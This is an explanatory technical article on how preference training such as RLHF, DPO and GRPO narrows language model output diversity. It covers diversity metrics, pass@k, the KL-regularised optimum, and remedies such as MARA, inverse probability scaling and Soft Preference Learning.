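# Keeping Language Model Outputs Diverse After RLHF: Entropy Bonuses, Policy Ensembles and Best-of-n Sampling

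## What output diversity, coverage and the three substitutes are

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each one, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Output diversity is how much those responses differ. Coverage is the share of good answers found, or of solvable problems solved, in a given number of responses. Training a model on human preferences usually improves its typical answer but reduces both diversity and coverage. Practitioners try to make up for the loss with entropy bonuses, policy ensembles or best-of-n sampling.

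Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where the model is called a policy and written π. The expression π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x.

### How post-training works

A base model has learned only to continue text. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on prompts paired with good responses so that it answers a question instead of extending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adds two stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. In the first, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, typically four to nine. Developers split each ranking into pairs and fit a reward model, a network that gives response y to prompt x a single score r(x, y). They fit it so that the probability of an annotator preferring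 y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses likelier. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

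and both averages run over responses drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is ordinarily a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The KL penalty grows without limit as π moves probability onto text that π_ref would almost never produce, which keeps the policy away from degenerate responses that happen to score well. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used β = 0.05. The KL term is a choice and not part of the definition: Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the same objective with an unspecified regulariser in its place.

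Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut through this pipeline. The penalised objective has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Two responses to one prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference policy and the preference pair:

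−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]), with y₁ the preferred response.

Developers can minimise it on a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the reward model. Practitioners call these signals verifiable rewards and often train on them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses and the checker scores each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct response and lowers it for tokens in the others, with a clipping rule that limits each step. If all four are right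 or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Training with verifiable rewards often omits the KL penalty. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues report that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 and of Mistral's Magistral dropped it, while the Qwen 3 team regularised entropy to keep it steady or rising.

### Entropy of tokens and of whole responses

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: −Σ p log p, summed over the outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has one. A language model has entropy at two levels. Token entropy at step t is the uncertainty about the next token, given the prompt and the text so far:

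H_t = −Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) log π(v | x, y_<t), summed over the vocabulary.

Work on reinforcement learning usually reports its average over the positions of a response and then over responses, which is the definition of policy entropy in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). Sequence entropy is the uncertainty about the whole response:

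H(π) = −Σ_y π(y | x) log π(y | x), summed over all possible responses.

By the chain rule of probability, sequence entropy equals the expected *sum* of the token entropies along a response. The reported figure is the average token entropy, which can change without a matching change in sequence entropy.

Suppose a prompt asks for a pet, and only four responses are possible, each two tokens long.

| Policy | "A cat" | "A dog" | "One cat" | "One dog" | Sequence entropy | Average token entropy | Entropy over animals |
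|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Varied animal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 bit | 1 bit |
| Varied wording | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 bit | 0 |

The lower two policies have the same token-level and sequence-level entropy, but one of them always recommends a cat. If the even policy opened every response with the same eight words of pleasantries, its sequence entropy would still be 2 bits and its choice of pet would be as open as before, but its average entropy over the ten tokens would fall from 1 bit to 0.2.

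The last column is a simple example of semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning and then takes the entropy over the groups. Researchers disagree about whether raising token entropy also raises semantic entropy. One reason to treat them separately is that *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from that of generated outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

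### Measuring how much responses differ

A diversity score depends on which responses are scored together. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took one response to each prompt and scored those 500 as a single set. A model that always writes the same poem about a given subject has no per-prompt diversity. Its across-prompt diversity can still be high, but is lower if the poems on different subjects share the same structure and stock phrases.

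The oldest measures count distinct n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, as a share of all n-grams in the set. They take little compute and measure variety in wording. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to answer questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" with sets of replies that varied either in content or only in form. "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" share almost no words but mean the same thing. Human raters could distinguish such sets from ones with different content, but the n-gram score could not. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the same gap in trained models. On a story-writing task, an adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a post-trained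 one, while a measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The second measure, embedding distance, uses a separate network to turn each response into a vector. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Paraphrases get similar vectors, which removes much of the n-gram problem. But an average distance does not show how many different answers there were, because two tight clusters far apart can score the same as an even scatter. The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues also report, is computed from the same similarities. It gives an effective number of dissimilar responses, ranging from 1, when all are identical, up to the sample size.

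Counting distinct meanings is the most direct way to measure diversity, but it requires a rule for when two responses count as the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100, where it matched the human label 79% of the time. Their measure, distinct_k, is the number of groups the classifier finds among k responses. This count is affected by the classifier's errors and ignores proportions, so nine cats and one dog count as two groups, just as five of each would.

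Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, tested how well different diversity measures match human judgement. Annotators judged which of two models showed the wider range of ideas on 50 practical puzzles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, semantic entropy scored 0.56, embedding similarity 0.49 and distinct n-grams 0.34 to 0.37. The study was small, with only three models, and no measure did very well. The choice of measure seems to matter less for ranking methods by diversity. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares scores from a language model judge, embeddings and n-grams over 60 combinations of model, dataset and method, and reports that all three types of score support the same conclusions about which methods are more diverse. They agreed less on individual outputs, and the n-gram scores were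 already near their maximum when the judge's rating was only 2 or 3 out of 5.

None of these metrics accounts for quality, and random characters would score well on most of them. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes a remedy called effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among responses that pass a quality threshold. Zhang and colleagues instead model a user who asks for another response with probability 0.8 each time and gains nothing from a repeated response.

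### Coverage and pass@k

Where a checker can tell right from wrong, the usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If a single response is correct with probability p, and the responses are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

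pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-subsets that contain no correct response. With n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, three of the six pairs miss the correct response and the estimate is 0.5; the naive formula gives 0.44. Researchers average the result over a set of problems.

A policy can have a higher pass@1 than another policy but a much lower pass@64. For example, a narrow policy might solve problem A with probability 0.9 and problem B with probability 0.001, while a broad policy solves them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.05.

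| Responses per problem | Narrow: A | Narrow: B | Narrow: average | Broad: A | Broad: B | Broad: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.062 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The broad policy is ahead from the third response on. The narrow policy would need about 3,300 attempts at B to match what the broad one reaches in 64. Extra attempts help most when p is small but not negligible, and they are wasted on a problem the policy already solves nearly every time.

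Pass@k is only a loose measure of diversity, though some papers treat it as one. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses both pass@k and a count of different answers to describe the loss of diversity in training. On any one problem, pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct, so a policy that always writes the same correct proof scores 1. Averaged over problems, pass@k reflects whether the policy keeps some chance of success on each of them.

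Pass@k also depends on somebody being able to recognise the correct response. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of their code model, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt, and 77.5% had at least one correct program among 100 attempts. When they picked one of the 100 programs by average log-probability, without running the tests, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

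### Two needs and three substitutes

Varied output matters for two reasons. First, many people send similar requests to the same model, such as asking for a holiday destination or a view on a contested question. Each person sees one response, so the loss appears only across the whole population, when thousands of people get the same few answers. Nobody filters these responses before they arrive, so every one has to be good, and they have to differ in ways a reader would care about. Second, a search program draws many attempts at one problem and needs only one to succeed. Bad attempts waste only compute if a checker catches them, and variety among the correct ones adds nothing. Karouzos and colleagues name both losses, weaker inference-time search and more uniform output on creative and value-laden tasks. Counts of distinct meanings suit the first use and pass@k suits the second, and a method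 may do well on one and poorly on the other.

The three substitutes enter the pipeline at different points. An entropy bonus acts during training, by adding α times the policy's entropy to the objective, which rewards the policy for keeping probability on several responses. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) does this in preference training by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy part and a part for likelihood under the reference policy, each with its own weight. In training on verifiable rewards, the bonus is typically the averaged token entropy (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SCOPE-RL*). For a policy ensemble, developers prepare several policies and pool their responses at inference. The members can be separate models, or one model under several system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request), as in *One Model, Many Modes*.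 Best-of-n sampling acts only at inference and leaves the weights unchanged. The system draws n responses, scores them with a reward model or checker, and gives the user only the highest-scoring one. Kirk and colleagues used n = 16, drawing from the supervised fine-tuned model.

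## How much diversity preference training removes, and why

Kirk and colleagues published the first systematic measurement in 2023, using models that are small by today's standards. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each post, they compared a set of 16 summaries from the supervised fine-tuned model with a set of 16 from the RLHF model.

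Two of their three diversity measures were distinct n-grams, adjusted for length, and embedding distance. The third uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of outputs scores higher when its members contradict each other more and imply each other less.

Per prompt, RLHF scored far below fine-tuning on the first two measures and about the same on the third. Across prompts it was still less diverse, but only slightly. They then repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models, at five sizes. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, gave these scores:

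| Measure | Per prompt: fine-tuned | Per prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: fine-tuned | Across prompts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Inference score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

This RLHF model wrote almost the same summary every time it saw a given post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the fine-tuned model's. The smallest OPT model did lose some diversity across prompts: embedding distance fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

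The finding comes from one task. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on models trained to follow instructions and saw no meaningful differences. They suspected that the measures, designed for short texts, were at fault, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers, which distorts the scores.

### Best-of-16 and the KL penalty in the same experiment

The same study included best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model, at temperature 0.7 (temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely). GPT-4 judged each method's responses against reference answers. Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarising Reddit posts, and also at summarising news articles, which were not in either method's training data. But RLHF won on all three instruction-following test sets. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the ranking changed, but pointed out that the tasks and the training procedures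 both differed.

Across prompts, best-of-16 outputs were at least as diverse as the fine-tuned model's on the n-gram and embedding measures. Best-of-16 and RLHF used the same reward model, so the reward model's scoring alone cannot explain why RLHF lost diversity across prompts. The experiment compared per-prompt diversity, where RLHF had lost most, only for the fine-tuned and RLHF models. Producing sixteen best-of-16 outputs for one post would take 256 samples, and if the reward model's scores strongly favored one kind of summary, those outputs might be much the same. The experiment therefore does not show whether best-of-n sampling avoids the main loss.

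They also varied the KL penalty, training models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Per-prompt diversity fell as β rose, even though a larger β ought to preserve more of the fine-tuned model's diversity. Quality generally fell too.

### Which stage of training narrows the model

Kirk's baseline was a fine-tuned model, so the experiment could not measure how much diversity fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues started from the base model and examined 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. Its developers had trained one base model along several routes and released the intermediate stages. The Think route fine-tunes on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, and the Instruct route on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. Both continue with DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable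 rewards. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

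Nearly all of Think's diversity loss happened at fine-tuning, while Instruct lost a large further share at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because Think's two teachers write in a narrower range of ways than Instruct's many sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's already narrowed checkpoint, which complicates the comparison but also shows that training on broader data can restore some diversity. This retraining recovered a median of 40% of what Think had lost. Switching off Think's written reasoning at inference recovered almost none, so the narrowing was in the weights, not the reasoning format.

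RL-Zero kept its diversity, but the quality of its outputs was much lower. Its variants solved 50 to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. In story writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the diversity, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

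Some of the lost variety was incorrect answers. Karouzos and colleagues recomputed diversity among correct responses only, on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and under 10% on another. On that last benchmark, the base model had looked diverse mainly because it wrote many different wrong programs.

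In a second study of the same kind, most of the loss also came at fine-tuning. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt from each stage of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family. They fed the ten responses one after another to a separate base model and measured how surprising the last was given the other nine. The last response is easier to predict when the responses are repetitive. Because random text would also score as surprising, they multiplied the result by a coherence score. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning accounted for about three quarters of that drop, and for 63% of the drop on 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers. Some of the drop at fine-tuning may come from the prompt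 format, because the base model received bare prompts and the later stages received them in a chat format.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity but DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

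Differences in fine-tuning data could explain much of this disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two independent model responses to a prompt match by the same chance for the human data. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human-written programs, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

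They also proved that if p is the distribution of the target data and q is the model's distribution, their coincidence probabilities differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q). Fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so with enough data the model's diversity must approach that of the data, whether the data are broad or narrow. A model fine-tuned on the output of two teachers will therefore approach the diversity of their combined output.

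Researchers questioned the focus on RLHF early on. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the research company Conjecture, compared two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation: text-davinci-002, fine-tuned on highly rated samples, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. When asked for a random integer up to 100, the fine-tuned model put most of its probability on 97, while the RLHF model did not. The post used a handful of prompts and measured the entropy of a single next token. One commenter objected that a model can have many options at each word and still end every story at a wedding party. The commenter had written poetry with both models and found the RLHF model less varied.

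A controlled experiment suggests that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all narrow a model when the training signal is one-sided. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They used each method to train models towards one side. With all three, that side came to dominate the models' answers to unseen questions, including ones on new topics. With supervised fine-tuning, this took a small fraction of one pass through the data.

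The models also became harder to steer. When a prompt told them to answer from the opposing view, they increasingly gave the trained answer anyway, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise which answer expressed which view. The models regained much of their steerability, and their default answers stayed mostly the same. Prompting for variety may therefore recover less than a user would expect, although the one-sided training in this study is much simpler than what commercial developers do.

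### The distribution that the RLHF objective favours

For the reinforcement learning stage there is an exact account of what ideal training would produce. Leaving out the prompt, the quantity that RLHF maximises is

J(π) = E[R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], with y drawn from π.

DPO relies on the exact solution of this objective, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z. To see why it is the solution, put the matching reward, R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, into J. That cancels π_ref and leaves

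J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π* itself. Better optimisation brings the policy closer to π*, so if π* is narrow, perfect training produces a narrow model.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out how narrow it is by comparing two answers. Z cancels in the ratio:

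log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If the reference policy gives two answers the same probability and the first has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes the first e^(0.1/β) times as likely as the second.

| β | How much likelier the better-scored answer becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.05 | 7.4 times |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 times |
| 0.001 | e^100, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times |

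GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the KL penalty coefficient. If a reward model fitted to human preferences scores one answer 0.1 higher than another, about 52.5% of annotators would prefer the first. Yet with a coefficient of 0.001, the optimal policy would almost never give the second. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that this is how RLHF over-represents majority preferences.

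When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference policy, for every β. This is usual with verifiable rewards, where each correct answer scores 1. If the reference policy gives one correct solution 15 times the probability of another, so does the optimal policy. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change this ratio.

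When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a familiar answer has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference policy, and an unfamiliar one has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The two are equally likely when β = (1.0 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.13. The familiar answer is more likely when β is higher than this and the unfamiliar one when it is lower, so both stay common only when β is close to 0.13.

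Reversing the KL penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) also leaves two answers with the same reward in the same probability ratio as under π_ref. This reversal is often suggested, and researchers often describe the reversed penalty as covering all modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. Answers with the same reward have the same denominator, so their ratio doesn't change.

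Human preferences may tilt the rewards towards familiar answers. Skobelev and colleagues summarise evidence that annotators favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when those responses are no more correct than others. Suppose this bias adds a term a · log π_ref(y) to the learned reward. Substituting it into the formula raises π_ref(y) to the power 1 + a/β. If a = β, a 3-to-1 ratio between equally good answers becomes 9 to 1, and if a = 10β, it becomes about 177,000 to 1. More preference data would not remove the bias, since it comes from the annotators' own preferences.

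The formula does not explain all of Kirk and colleagues' results. At β = 1, even a reward gap of 1 makes an answer only 2.7 times more likely, so the optimal policy should be fairly close to the fine-tuned model and almost as diverse. Kirk and colleagues found their lowest diversity at high β, which suggests that PPO had not reached the optimum. Dierking and colleagues used a fixed set of answers for each question in their RLHF runs, so they could compute the expected reward and the KL term exactly, without sampling. In those runs, a weaker KL penalty made the trained view more dominant and the model harder to steer, as the formula predicts.

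### How the updates favour answers that are already common

GX-Chen and colleagues also showed the formula's limits by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of 1s to 2s. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model preferred before training, but a few settled on 2. The optimal policy would never reverse the original preference, so something in the training process must have caused the switch to 2.

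Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a simple policy that gives each possible answer i its own adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities p_i. Training raises the expected reward in very small steps, without a KL penalty. An answer's advantage a_i is its reward minus the current average reward. The score of answer i then changes at the rate p_i · a_i, and so

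d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

The factor p_i appears because the policy learns about an answer only when it samples it. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers make up the other 0.6. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. Their scores rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06. The more common answer pulls ahead although the two are equally good, and it gains faster as its lead grows. A common answer's score can even rise faster than a better answer's. An answer with probability 0.5 and advantage 0.1 has a rate of 0.05, ten times that of an answer with probability 0.01 and advantage 0.5.

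Sinha and colleagues showed this effect in a small grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Under GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, the policy found both early on but later went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. An answer that a language model can word in many ways probably has a similar initial advantage.

Their theorem supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty a developer adds. A KL penalty changes the objective so that the optimum is π*, which can keep several answers. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratio drifts only through sampling noise. Once wrong answers become rare, correct ones have advantages near zero and the drift slows. The theorem fits best where training starts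 with many wrong answers and has no KL penalty, as is common with verifiable rewards. Token-level causes of entropy loss also operate in that setting.

### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

If the reward and the objective cause the narrowing, changing the reward should reduce it. GX-Chen and colleagues designed mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA) to make all good answers equally likely under the optimal policy. For each batch of sampled responses, the algorithm works as follows:

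1. Set a threshold τ above which a response counts as good. With a checker this can be a fixed value, and with a reward model it can be an upper percentile of the batch.
2. Among the good responses, choose as anchor z the one with the highest probability under the reference policy.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). Leave the other rewards unchanged.
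4. Update the policy as usual.

Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good response gets the same probability. The adjustments are small. A response that is 15 times less likely than the anchor under the reference policy gets a bonus of 0.14 at β = 0.05, or 0.003 at β = 0.001.

On the task with two valid numbers, many MARA runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while still earning nearly full reward. The results on open-ended text were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts, then tested it on prompts that allow many answers. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a group-based algorithm similar to GRPO.

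| Model | Reward on test prompts | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest test rewards and the most varied wording. Its embedding distance was no higher than GRPO's, and every trained model scored below the untrained one on that measure. The counts in the last column have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed penalty clearly beats RLOO. Ordinary training had also removed very little diversity by that count, so MARA had little to restore.

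One likely reason for the mixed result is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than of meanings, so an idea with a thousand good phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. Longer texts also tend to have lower probability under the reference policy, so they receive larger bonuses once they pass the threshold.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA in drug design, where a model proposes molecules and a simulator scores them. MARA produced 4 to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard method. The two methods were about equal on broader measures of structural diversity.

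### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues instead cancel the factor p_i in the update. Their method, inverse probability scaling, adds two steps to GRPO. After sampling a group of responses, the algorithm extracts the final answer from each and counts how often each answer occurs. It then divides each response's reward by the frequency of its answer, with a minimum frequency ε to prevent extreme values.

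Take a group of eight responses in which six give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B and one is wrong.

| Response | Ordinary reward | Ordinary advantage | Frequency of the answer | Scaled reward | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A (six times) | 1 | +0.38 | 0.75 | 1.33 | −0.29 |
| Correct answer B (once) | 1 | +0.38 | 0.125 | 8 | +2.60 |
| Wrong answer (once) | 0 | −2.65 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.87 |

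Ordinary GRPO reinforces A in six responses and B in one. Scaling strongly raises B's probability and slightly lowers A's, although A is correct. Sinha and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the policy converges to giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Equally good answers therefore become equally common. But an answer with half the maximum reward is still half as likely as the best one, so graded rewards can lower average quality.

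They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. In one type of puzzle, the valid answers are all the causal diagrams consistent with some observations; in another, the block structures that match a view from above; and in the third, the logical formulas that fit given inputs and outputs. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and measured the share of valid answers that repeated sampling recovered. FlowRL, the third method in the comparison, trains a policy to match the distribution of rewards.

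| Method | Causal diagrams | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, and GRPO and FlowRL used the same KL penalty and number of samples. But the result on causal diagrams depends heavily on the settings. With groups of four responses, the method recovered 17.6%, hardly more than GRPO. With ε at 0.2, it recovered 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64, so there is no steady trend with group size.

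On one drug-design task, Sinha and colleagues report 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT. On a harder task, they report 1,478 compared with 1. The second comparison calls for caution because REINVENT found 5,433 molecules when GX-Chen and colleagues ran it on a task with the same name and threshold. The two REINVENT runs must have been set up differently, and using the weaker one as the baseline makes the improvement look larger.

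Inverse probability scaling needs answers that a program can count, such as puzzle solutions or the final number in a math problem. Almost every story or piece of advice is a unique text, so each would appear only once in the group and the scaling would treat them all alike. A developer would first have to cluster such responses by meaning. The method also does not carry over directly to PPO, which learns from value estimates rather than outcome counts.

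The puzzle results support the diagnosis for tasks with countable answers, since changing only the reward preserved many solutions that ordinary training had dropped. The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing. Neither method reverses the loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues and Khoriaty and colleagues found at supervised fine-tuning, because both compute their corrections from responses in the current batch. An answer that fine-tuning has made too rare to sample therefore receives no bonus.

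## Entropy bonuses in preference training

MARA and inverse probability scaling change the reward. An entropy bonus leaves the reward alone and changes the rest of the objective, where the KL penalty already contains a bonus of this kind. Averaging the two logarithms in the KL divergence separately gives

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the sequence entropy. H(π, π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y)] is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes responses that are improbable under the reference policy. The KL penalty therefore adds β to the training objective for each unit of entropy and subtracts β for each unit of cross-entropy. A developer who raises β to get more variety also keeps the policy closer to the reference, including any narrow habits the reference has.

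### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two parts their own weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

With α = β this is the standard objective. The argument that solved the KL-penalised objective solves this one too, and the optimum is

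π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x).

The same steps as for DPO turn this into a loss for preference pairs:

−log σ(α log[π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x)] − β log[π_ref(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]), with y₁ the preferred response.

A developer who already runs DPO only has to change one coefficient. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the same loss but sets the entropy weight below the cross-entropy weight, to make the policy more concentrated rather than more diverse.

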